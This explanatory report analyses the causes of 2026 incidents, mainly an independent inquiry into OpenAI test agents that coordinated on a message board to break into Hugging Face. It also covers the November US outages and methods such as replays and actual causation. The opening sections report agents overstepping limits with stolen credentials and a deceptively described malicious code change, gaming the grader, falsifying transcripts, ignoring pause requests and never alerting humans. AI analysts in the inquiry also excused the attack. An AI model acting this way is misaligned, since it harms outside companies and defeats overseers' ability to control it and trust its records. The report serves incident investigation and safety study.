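The host name is much stronger evidence than the other two matches, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to send traffic through a server inside OpenAI. If the two credentials were among those that users had exposed online, another attacker could have found them, and outsiders could also have used the storage account because its credentials had leaked. The three matches together are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

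Investigators established whose agents were responsible before they understood why the agents had acted as they did. They also needed records from both companies, because Hugging Face had the host name and OpenAI had the agents. OpenAI does not say whether anyone at Hugging Face had recognised the host name.

OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so the test favours the system. An alert alone would not have been enough, since staff received one on 27 June and let the run continue.

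### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and collected about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents communicated on the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

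At first, OpenAI gave the investigators only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection leaves out most agents that stayed out of the attack, so it can't show what share of agents joined. It may also leave out many that did join. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages on the attack and matched a quarter of them.

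OpenAI then provided about 1,200 transcripts, chosen using a simpler rule, that the agent's record had to mention the message board. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had written them and six more to a particular agent, but could not place the last one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. That is a little optimistic, because one failure in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%. Many transcripts also had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they could read a bit over 90% of the activity.

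The fuller data let them correct some of their mistakes. They had thought that "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, was a stage of some project. Once they could match messages to authors, they saw that it was the name of one of the most important agents on the board.

### Rebuilding the times

To show that one agent influenced another, an investigator has to know which of them acted first. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. However, agents often happened to see the time while they worked, for example in a reply from a website. Wijk and colleagues used these moments as fixed points and spread the steps between them evenly:

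time of step n = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (n − n₁) ÷ (n₂ − n₁)

Here the agent saw time t₁ at step n₁ and time t₂ at step n₂. If it saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160, the formula gives 10:10 for step 120.

The investigators tested the method by hiding one known time and estimating it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. These figures overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to come in clusters, which makes the hidden one easy to estimate. Where known times were sparse, errors could be much larger, up to about nine hours. As a second check, OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators had estimated the times of ten of these, and their estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

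The reconstructed times are therefore good enough to show how the attack grew from hour to hour, but not which of two agents had an idea first if they acted within a minute of each other. Investigators of the Iberian blackout faced a harder version of this problem because of mismatched clocks.

### What the group did that one agent could not

Most of these agents ran on the same model and had similar tasks, so they might have behaved alike without influencing one another. The investigators could tell coincidence from influence by reading the agents' reasoning, as the history of the board's mailboxes shows. On 9 July an agent created a folder where others could leave messages for it, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent did the same. Its reasoning described the idea as a new solution to the crowded board, so it had probably invented the mailbox independently. Later that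 day a third agent copied the idea. It looked at a mailbox, wrote that it would use "this new convention" (in the investigators' paraphrase) and created its own. Researchers studying Moltbook could rarely make this distinction because they did not have the agents' reasoning.

The best evidence that the group could do more than any member could alone comes from experiments on the test's grader, the program that scores an agent's answer. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot observe its own grading. Some agents arranged for information about the grader to reach the board after they had stopped. These agents gained nothing and risked failing their tasks, but others could learn from the results. The group learned part of the command that started the grader, which no isolated agent could have observed.

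Other agents risked their own tasks to run experiments that might help everyone. Recruiter agents, which looked for volunteers with little working time left, often pressured them to do so. One agent, the successor to the board's founder, handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, either directly or through others.

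The attack on Hugging Face spread the same way. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read private files, and another repeated the method and posted it. The share of the board's agents taking part then rose from about 20% to more than 90%, with new arrivals joining almost immediately.

Wijk and colleagues judge that a single agent of similar ability, even one running for a very long time, would probably not have reached several of the milestones that the agents reached as a group. They caution that it is hard to know how difficult these milestones were without further experiments. Some of the coordination was wasted or harmful, and agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause.

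Agents also spread a mistake through the board. Within hours of setting it up, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting those flags, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents had obtained them. But some agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check this. Each newcomer then read on the board that submitting the flags would fail, and hundreds of agents spent days looking for a way around the nonexistent check.

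### Impossible tasks, a shared credential and the messages

Several ordinary faults contributed to the incident, and the evidence is strongest for impossible tasks. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents with harder tasks also tended to work for longer, and OpenAI found that longer reasoning made an agent more likely to join the board. The figures therefore can't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of working longer.

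The shared credential made the first board possible, but it was not necessary for the July incident. OpenAI removed it from new runs in the repair of 5 and 6 July, but the agents found another weakness in the same server and had a new board within a day of the restart. The server itself may have been necessary, since it connected the sandboxes.

A third condition was the test set-up, in which OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. In later experiments, which it calls preliminary, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get.

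None of these conditions explains why 700 agents attacked the same company. One agent's reasoning combined two of the causes: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post OpenAI published with the technical report, describes another agent that paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. A peer then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents could also restrain one another through messages. When one asked on the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

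Most agents still seem to have joined to advance their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By its count, 97 wanted access to the grader or information about it, 25 had been assigned the work by another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and nobody checked the classifications in detail. The result still fits an emergent interaction, because the agents were reacting to what others had found.

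A few agents might have broken into Hugging Face without the board. In May a single agent used an exposed credential to search Hugging Face for a missing file, and Anthropic's models got into outside systems on their own. But an isolated agent would have had to find the credentials, the flaws and a route to the internet by itself, in the time allowed for one task. The messages were most likely necessary for an attack on this scale, though some form of it might have happened without them.

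Wijk and colleagues could not test this directly because they had no access to the research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. With access, Wijk and colleagues could have replayed some runs with the messages removed, much as Anthropic altered the evidence in its transcripts. Locking away a dangerous model is sensible, but here it also prevented the best test of the cause.

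### Altered records

Investigators also could not fully trust the agents' transcripts. Because the agents wrongly expected the grader to read the transcripts, they looked for ways to falsify them, and some succeeded. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, misstate what an agent did or what result it got. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears in the transcript with the output "SPOOFTEST". More advanced methods let an agent run one command while its transcript showed another.

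All the false entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognise. This is partly reassuring, because they would expect to see some intermediate cases if agents had moved on to serious falsification. But good forgeries are made to be hard to find, and the automated search missed some of the tests.

OpenAI's technical report seems to contradict this finding. It says none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but Wijk and colleagues found the false entries in transcripts OpenAI had given them.

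Investigators could compare the transcripts with two other records. The first was the agents' written reasoning, which they showed no interest in falsifying and often used to describe their tampering openly. It helped to expose false records of what agents did, although written reasoning had been an unreliable guide to motives in Anthropic's incidents. The second was the message board, which held its own copies of what agents had written. Some agents tried to delete messages. Wijk and colleagues saw no attempt succeed, but they can't rule out that one did, because agents had gained control of the server by 19 July and OpenAI copied the board a day later.

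### AI systems as analysts

The investigators could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours to finish. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages.

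The analysts were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst defended the omission by saying that the other agents had approved the change.

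GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, since it had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident they would have detected any. This matters most for findings that something was rare or absent. For example, they report that agents very rarely considered telling a human what was happening and that none told one. An analyst that overlooked or excused relevant passages could have produced the same result. Findings that people could check against a second source, such as the reconstructed times, are more reliable.

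### Who set the terms

OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" caused by an unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. In its blog post, it also calls the incident a "warning shot". The two descriptions are compatible, but the individual causes were less unusual than their combination. Agents had been improvising message boards since May, and they rebuilt one within a day of losing it. The UK institute's tests also found unsanctioned behaviour in models other than OpenAI's.

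*OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that OpenAI wrongly treats its problem as mostly "prosaic". The failed repair in July supports this argument, because the behaviour returned despite a competent server fix. But OpenAI's plans go beyond security and include training models to be more careful about messages from other agents.

Mowshowitz also objects that a team saw the message board in late May but neither intervened nor told senior staff. He criticizes the technical report for quoting almost none of the models' or employees' reasoning. The blog post partly answers the complaint about the models by quoting several agents. But the technical report does not explain why staff thought the June run could continue, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responded to such signs.

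The only account of how OpenAI missed the cause is the company's own. OpenAI limited the outside inquiry to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message board in May, the later attack on OpenAI's systems, how the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI had investigated.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the inquiry's report. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR took no payment apart from the free computing credits.

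METR defends these terms in a footnote, where Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced decisions in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Their admission is a reason to be cautious about the report's tone, including its praise for OpenAI's openness, but less of a reason to doubt the main findings, several of which are unflattering to OpenAI.

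A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and accused it of taking full credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after American transport accidents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had asked for "radical transparency" in July, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. But as Platformer points out, OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail or let the outside researchers in. METR could have refused the terms but had no power to demand better ones.

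## The American outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft's email, the air traffic control network, several banks and other large systems failed one after another. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) lists the outages, and *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) names three of the banks. The faults may have been separate, and the American public risked seeing them as a single problem. OpenAI's staff had made the opposite mistake before the Hugging Face intrusion, when they treated signs of one problem as separate faults.

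| System | What happened | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Email and other services failed for almost a day | A Windows defect, according to Microsoft |
| Air traffic control | Departures stopped nationwide for more than four hours | A badly installed router, according to the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| Bank of America, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase | Banking services failed | Security patches, according to a senator's office and a newspaper |
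| National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information failed | A botched patch, according to the senator's office |
| United Airlines | A 15-hour system failure delayed and cancelled flights | None in Tangermann's list |
| Apple | The App Store and Apple Pay stopped working | None in Tangermann's list |

### A Windows defect at Microsoft

Connections to Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, pass through gateway servers. In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) traces the outage to a Windows defect that existed only in the configuration these servers use. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that a July update introduced the defect, which caused no trouble for more than three months. The defect could use up a server's processor time and memory under heavy load. The problem was worse on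 newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had mostly tested the update on less powerful ones.

On 12 November, some servers were out of service, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American office workers were at their busiest. Whenever a server stopped responding, Microsoft's automation sent that server's traffic to healthy ones, which then stopped responding too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If total traffic stays the same and 14% of the servers are unavailable, as Microsoft first estimated, each remaining server carries about 16% more than usual (1 ÷ 0.86). With 80% unavailable, each carries five times its usual load.

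The defect caused a single server to fail, and the automatic rerouting spread the failure to most of the servers. Waiting traffic then kept the outage going. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), it swamped each server as soon as engineers restarted it.

Microsoft states that the three conditions would have been harmless without the defect. The defect had also been harmless without the conditions, so both pass the but-for test, though only the defect was abnormal. The recovery supports Microsoft's explanation. Engineers began restoring the earlier code at 07:20 UTC on Friday, and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* gives 16:10 UTC as the end of the disruption. The outage had begun at 16:20 UTC the day before, so the repaired servers soon ran through the same busy hours and kept working. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft may also have had more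 servers available on Friday.

### One router, three explanations

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that flights did not resume until 8:15 p.m. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations but cautioned that the ground stop had not directly caused all of them.

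The explanation became more specific over the following weeks. The FAA at first mentioned only communication issues at several centres. CBS News's *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) reported, citing sources, that a network update had led to a reboot and a crash. The FAA then said that roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had destabilised its ageing equipment. Its early findings pointed to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a Juniper router.

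The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites. That is good evidence that the flood depended on equipment inside the FAA's own network, but it does not show whether blocking one site would have been enough. The organisations involved disagree about why the flood started:

| Who | Explanation | Who would have to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Juniper | The router worked as its installer had configured it | L3Harris |
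| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible | The router's manufacturer |
| Bryan Bedford, head of the FAA | It was a "bad installation" on a faulty line | L3Harris, and whoever maintains the line |

None of the three makes its own organisation mainly responsible for the repair, although Bedford has said he takes full responsibility. L3Harris (2026) adds that a recent change from copper to fibre on one circuit made the incompatibility worse. The company has asked the manufacturer for new software. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) quotes Bedford's testimony to Congress on 1 December that the router "couldn't configure itself properly" because of a fault in the main fibre line. He called this the preliminary root cause.

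L3Harris describes an interaction in which two devices that each work on their own cause a flood together. Juniper implies a misconfiguration. Both could be right, because a setting can determine whether two devices interact this way, just as the waiting time between retries can determine whether a retry storm starts.

After the outage, the FAA switched off the function involved on more than 60 other Juniper routers. Those routers had apparently been running without flooding the network, so the function alone was probably not enough to cause the outage. El Dorado's faulty line is an obvious difference, but it does not explain why the FAA also traced the trouble to Amarillo. Installing the router was also a human decision. Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that the router went in despite the problem with the line,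 and Aero Crew News' *FAA Chief Details How Arkansas Router Installation Triggered Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) calls the installation "forced".

### Cyberattack, rogue AI, old computers or patches

Many people first suspected a coordinated cyberattack. In *Six Days in November*, Grech (2026) describes viral videos that linked the outages to Iranian sabotage of supermarket freezers in Europe, but he found no evidence behind them. A flood of connection attempts can look like an outside attack, and Cloudflare's engineers had wrongly suspected one a year earlier. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on 17 November that he was 98% certain the outages were not a cyberattack. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also saw no sign of a coordinated attack. Neither statement included findings that outsiders could check. The technical accounts from Microsoft and the FAA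 are better evidence, but they cover only two of the outages.

Others blamed rogue AI. A Fortune headline on 17 November described bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI". None of the causes given so far involves an agent acting by itself, though the idea was worth checking because AI agents had broken into real companies' systems that summer. Microsoft wrote on its status page that its outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", and Bedford said there was no evidence of anything AI-related in the ground stop. Grech objects that the FAA could not rule out AI before it knew the root cause. That is too strict, because even without knowing why the router failed, the agency could check whether anyone had used an AI tool in the installation.

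Mullin's explanation was that organisations were putting "new technology" on top of very old computer systems and overwhelming them. This fits the ground stop well, since a new router flooded ageing equipment, but it fits Microsoft's outage poorly because the defect did most harm on the newer servers.

The fourth explanation was a flood of security patches. AI models had become very good at finding flaws in software, and companies were rushing to fix those flaws before attackers could use similar models to exploit them. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that botched patches were linked to both the NSA outage and the bank outages. The Washington Sun reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress much the same. Clayton also pointed to companies patching on a "much larger scale" than before.

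There is good evidence of pressure to patch. Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 hired contractors patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Grech reports that Microsoft had shipped more patches in 2026 than in the two previous years combined. There is less evidence that patches caused these outages. Warner's office and the newspaper's sources may have relied on the same briefings, in which case they do not confirm each other. The banks and the NSA also had a reason to prefer this explanation, since an organisation that fails while repairing security flaws looks more diligent than one that fails through neglect.

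Microsoft's position is less clear. Grech reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, blamed a rush to patch flaws that AI had found, which seems to conflict with the company's status page. The two statements are compatible if people wrote and installed the patches without any AI agent taking part. But the defect dated from July, so a rush in November cannot have introduced it. An earlier rush might have, because Anthropic had given Microsoft and other companies access to its flaw-finding model in April. November's patching could also have reduced the number of servers available. Microsoft attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue the day before in its preliminary report, but its final report mentions planned maintenance, which can include installing patches.

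### What "AI caused it" can mean

The banks and the NSA reportedly told Congress that people had caused the outages while patching flaws that AI had found. According to the headline of Tangermann's article, however, they admitted that AI had caused the outages. "AI caused it" can refer to at least three different chains of events, and each calls for different evidence and a different remedy.

In the most direct case, an AI agent causes the outage by attacking a system or by breaking one it has permission to change, as Kiro reportedly did at Amazon. Investigators would look for the agent's transcript and for its credentials in the system's logs. The remedy would be to limit what agents can do or to train them to act more carefully. There is no public evidence that an agent caused the November outages in this way.

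An AI can also recommend a change that a person then approves. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that an AI tool may find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the repair will break, and that the person approving the repair sees only the recommendation. An investigator would need the tool's recommendation, the information it gave the reviewer and the reviewer's decision to establish that this had happened. If the tool had exaggerated the danger or left out a known risk, better human review might not be enough. Shah's description is plausible, but he did not connect it to a particular bank or patch.

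In the third case, AI discovers a flaw and people feel pressure to patch it too quickly. The AI may be entirely right about the flaw, and people may write, test and install the patch themselves. The banks and the NSA reportedly described this case. Restricting AI agents inside the affected company would not help, but more testing and an easy way to undo patches would. However, slower patching gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw. According to a research note from the investment firm Bridgewater, cited by Grech, the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation has fallen from about a month to 11 days.

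The but-for test can connect AI to an outage in all three cases, since the patch would not have been installed that week if AI had not found the flaw. But a flaw found by a human researcher could have led to the same hurried patch. In the third case, AI explains why there were so many patches but not why one of them broke a bank's systems.

### Whether the outages needed a common cause

Six or more large failures in six days look like too many for coincidence. Whether they are depends on how often such outages normally happen, and nobody has published a count that uses a consistent definition. Suppose, purely for illustration, that two occur in an average six days. If they occur independently and at a constant rate, the number in any six-day window follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2:

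P(seven or more) = 1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + … + 2⁶/6!) ≈ 0.0045

The chance of seven or more outages is about 0.5% for a six-day window chosen in advance. But people noticed this window because of what happened in it. A year has about 61 such windows, and the chance that at least one contains seven or more outages is 1 − 0.9955⁶¹, or about 24%. If the six days can begin on any day of the year, the chance is roughly 50%.

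The result also depends on how one counts. The list above has six outages if the three banks count as one and eight if they count separately:

| Outages counted | Chance in a given six days | Chance in at least one of 61 windows |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more | 1.7% | 64% |
| Seven or more | 0.5% | 24% |
| Eight or more | 0.1% | 6% |

The result depends even more on the assumed rate. The chance that a year includes a six-day window with seven or more outages is only about 0.5% if the average is one outage every six days, but 87% if the average is three. The calculation also treats all outages alike, although Grech counts only two earlier nationwide ground stops, in 2001 and 2023. Still, it shows that a cluster like this one could happen without a common cause.

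Shared patches would violate both assumptions. If several companies install the same faulty patch, their outages are not independent. Grech suggests a looser connection, in which AI tools sent many different patches to many organisations at once and each organisation broke in its own way. The outages could then be independent, but their rate would not be constant. If the patches doubled the expected number of outages in those six days to four, the chance of seven or more would be about 11% instead of 0.5%.

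Grech calls this a hypothesis, and part of his evidence is that Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase were all early partners in Anthropic's programme for finding flaws. This is weak evidence, because the programme recruited very large companies, whose outages also make national news. News coverage can also make outages seem more frequent, since reporters probably paid more attention to a bank's problems after the ground stop than they would have the week before.

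A longer record of outages would allow a better test. Microsoft releases many of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month, which in November was the 10th, two days before the first outage. If patching causes many large outages, such outages should also be more frequent in the days after other months' releases.

The ground stop is evidence against a single cause for all the outages. It began during work on a router and a fibre line, more than four hours after Microsoft's disruption had ended, and neither Bedford nor L3Harris attributes it to a security patch.

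### What would settle the open cases

Microsoft's outage is largely explained and the ground stop partly so. The others remain unexplained in any detail that an outsider could check.

| Outage | Open question | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Did a rush to patch contribute? | The reason for the July update, and the maintenance log for the missing servers |
| Air traffic control | Which was necessary: the settings, the mix of routers or the faulty line? | The router's saved configuration, and laboratory replays that change one factor at a time |
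| The three banks | Which change broke which system? | Each bank's log of changes, and what happened when it undid them |
| NSA | Was the patch itself faulty, or did staff install it badly? | The same records, which a cleared inspector could review in secret |
| United Airlines and Apple | What failed, and why? | A post-incident report from each company |

Some of the tests on the air traffic network began early. *FAA ground stop* (Kite, 2026) reported on 15 November that the FAA and L3Harris were examining the routers from both sites with help from Juniper, Cisco and the FBI. Including both the manufacturer and the installer in the tests is useful because each has a reason to look for the other's mistakes.

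Investigators would have stronger evidence that a patch caused a bank's outage if the service recovered when engineers removed that patch, or if the same patch caused the same failure on a test system. Timing alone would not be enough, because a bank with thousands of people working on patches may install some every day, so almost any outage would come within a day of one. To connect the outage to AI, investigators would also need the original report of the flaw the patch was meant to fix, which should show who or what found the flaw and how urgently the bank had to respond.

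## Tests that can separate the explanations

Laboratory replays that change one factor at a time, such as those the air traffic network needs, can show which factors were necessary for a failure but are less good at showing how factors combine. An investigator who suspects both the agents' reactions to one another and a rule of their shared system learns more by changing each separately and then both together.

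### Connected or isolated, rule in place or fixed

Suppose several AI agents share a database, and investigators suspect a rule that lets each agent repeat failed requests without limit. They run the same situation many times under four conditions. The failure rates here are invented:

| | Suspect rule in place | Rule fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents connected | 40% | 3% |
| Agents isolated | 4% | 2% |

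With the rule in place, connecting the agents raises the failure rate by 36 percentage points. With the rule fixed, it raises the rate by only one point. The difference between these two effects is the interaction term:

(40 − 4) − (3 − 2) = 40 − 4 − 3 + 2 = 35 points

If the effects of the two factors simply added up, the failure rate with both present would be 5%, which is the 2% baseline plus two points for the rule and one for the connection. The other 35 points appear only when the agents are connected and the rule is in place, so removing either factor prevents nearly all of the failures.

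Other results would support other explanations:

| What causes the failures | Connected, rule in place | Isolated, rule in place | Connected, rule fixed | Isolated, rule fixed | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and connection together | 40% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 35 |
| The rule | 40% | 39% | 3% | 2% | 0 |
| The connection | 40% | 3% | 39% | 2% | 0 |
| Either one | 40% | 39% | 38% | 2% | −35 |

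Investigators who change one factor at a time can reach opposite conclusions about the same system, depending on which factor they change first. In the original example, fixing the rule first lowers the rate from 40% to 3%, and isolating the agents then lowers it to 2%. The rule seems to account for 37 of the 38 points. If the investigators isolate the agents first, the connection seems to account for 36. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over both orders and gives the rule 19.5 points and the connection 18.5. That split may be fair, but it doesn't show that 35 of the 38 points depend on both factors.

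With 100 independent runs per condition, the 95% margin of error on the interaction term is about 11 points, so a result of 35 points is clearly above zero. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 500 runs per condition.

Isolating an agent from the others is difficult because it also removes the information they supply. A better test gives each agent a recording of what the others did, so it sees the same messages but none of them respond to its actions. Replacing one bookseller's program with a fixed price was a simple version of this test. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) discusses the same choice for trading programs, between replaying a recorded market to one program and simulating many programs that respond to one another. However, a recording becomes less realistic the further the agent departs from what it originally did.

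Some companies' tools already work in a similar way. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents. The system replays failures while independently changing the model, its instructions and its tools. If the replays can't isolate a cause, it keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown".

Natural experiments rarely include all four conditions. The five-second halt of 2010 and Moltbook's 44-hour shutdown each allowed little more than a before-and-after comparison, with several things changing at once.

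### When either cause would have been enough

The but-for test fails when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose a server crashes if it receives more than 100 requests a second, and agents A and B each send 120 a second at the same time. The server would still have crashed if only one of them had sent requests, so by the but-for test neither agent caused the crash.

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, offer a definition of an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event, that handles such cases. They write equations for how each event depends on others and then ask what would have happened under a change, much as the but-for test does. The difference is that they can change several events together or hold other facts fixed. Halpern later revised the definition. In the revised version, which Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use to assign responsibility among robots and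 AI agents, a set of events X caused an outcome if:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome would not have happened if X had been different while some set of other facts, W, stayed as they actually were.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

In the server example, removing both A and B prevents the crash, but removing only one does not, so X is the pair and W is empty. Du and Chen define each agent's responsibility as 1 divided by the total number of items in X and W, which gives A and B one half each. If ten agents had each sent enough requests to crash the server, each would get one tenth.

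Holding facts fixed matters when one cause acts before another. Suppose A's requests crash the server a second before B's arrive. Under the but-for test, A is still not a cause, because B's requests would have crashed the server anyway. But B's requests in fact did no damage, because the server was already down when they arrived. If an investigator holds that fact fixed and removes A's requests, the server stays up, so A is a cause and B is not.

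The main objection is that the verdict depends on which variables the investigator includes in the model. If the model for this second case has no variable for whether B's requests did any damage, A and B look alike and share responsibility again. Halpern and Pearl state that a causal claim holds only relative to a particular model. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011), by Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, accepts that judgments of actual causation are therefore subjective. This is a serious weakness in a dispute between companies, since a company whose model omits its own permission settings can never find them at fault. The definition of actual causation is also unsettled. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) calls Halpern and Pearl's definitions by far the most influential, but notes that dozens of papers have tried to improve on them.

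Even a correct causal finding can point to an innocent agent. Du and Chen describe an attacker that sends a harmful command only if a certain message from another agent is present. The other agent's message is then a but-for cause of the harm, and an accurate replay confirms it. They therefore find an agent culpable only if it also broke a duty that applied to it. This test works only if somebody has written down what each agent was supposed to do.

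### How many clean replays are enough

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so an AI agent may not repeat itself exactly. Fixing the random numbers does not always prevent this. Du and Chen explain that when a server handles several requests together, it may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. They get exact repeats only when the model's weights don't change and the runs take place one at a time on an otherwise idle server. Investigators who use a model on its developer's servers usually have to rely on statistics instead.

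One clean rerun after a repair therefore proves little. If a system fails with probability p in each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that n clean runs leave open at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n when n is large

| Clean runs in a row | Failure rate that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 95% |
| 10 | Up to 26% |
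| 100 | Up to 3% |
| 1,000 | Up to 0.3% |
| 3,000 | Up to 0.1% |

It takes about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a failure that happens once in a thousand runs. A company that runs 10,000 agents would expect about ten such failures, so the effort can be worthwhile.

Showing that a repair helped takes far fewer runs. If a system failed in 40% of runs before the repair, the chance of ten clean runs without any improvement is only 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). Ten clean runs are therefore strong evidence that the failure rate fell, but it could still be as high as 26%.

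For rare failures, investigators can reduce the number of runs they need by starting the replay late in the transcript. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Ruling out a rate that low by replaying from the beginning would take roughly 70,000 runs without a harmful result. But when the researchers started just before Mythos 5 published its harmful package, the model went ahead about 45% of the time, and at that rate a hundred replays are enough to detect a large change. However, a late start tests only the last decision, given everything that led up to it.

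The 3 ÷ n rule also assumes that the runs are independent and happen under the same conditions. Runs are not independent if agents leave files for later agents to find, as some did in the UK institute's tests. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating multi-agent systems, keeps conditions constant by recording the model version, its settings and every tool response, and feeding the same responses back during replay. It also tests combinations of causes only up to a declared size. If these tests find no cause, investigators may report finding none within that limit, but "never exoneration".

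### Simulating the crash of 2010

Researchers can't rerun the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, so they have built artificial markets. In an agent-based model, each simulated trader follows its own rule and sends orders to a shared order book. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* cites a 2012 model by Paddrik and colleagues that was used to test suspected causes of the crash. With such a model, researchers can remove the large seller or change the other traders' rules and see whether the price still collapses.

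*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) simulates the market at a quarter of its real size, following Paddrik and colleagues' method. Its traders are "zero-intelligence" agents, which place orders largely at random. One fund starts to sell at a pace calibrated to that of the 2010 seller. The simulated price crashes and recovers, and just before the crash the waiting buy orders almost disappear, as they did in the E-mini. However, the simulation does not reproduce the long period of volatility after the real crash, because its traders cannot respond to turmoil over time.

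If traders without strategies can produce a crash and a recovery, the shape of the price curve is poor evidence that real trading programs were reacting to one another's strategies. The missing volatility is better evidence that real traders' responses mattered later in the afternoon, though it does not show what those responses were.

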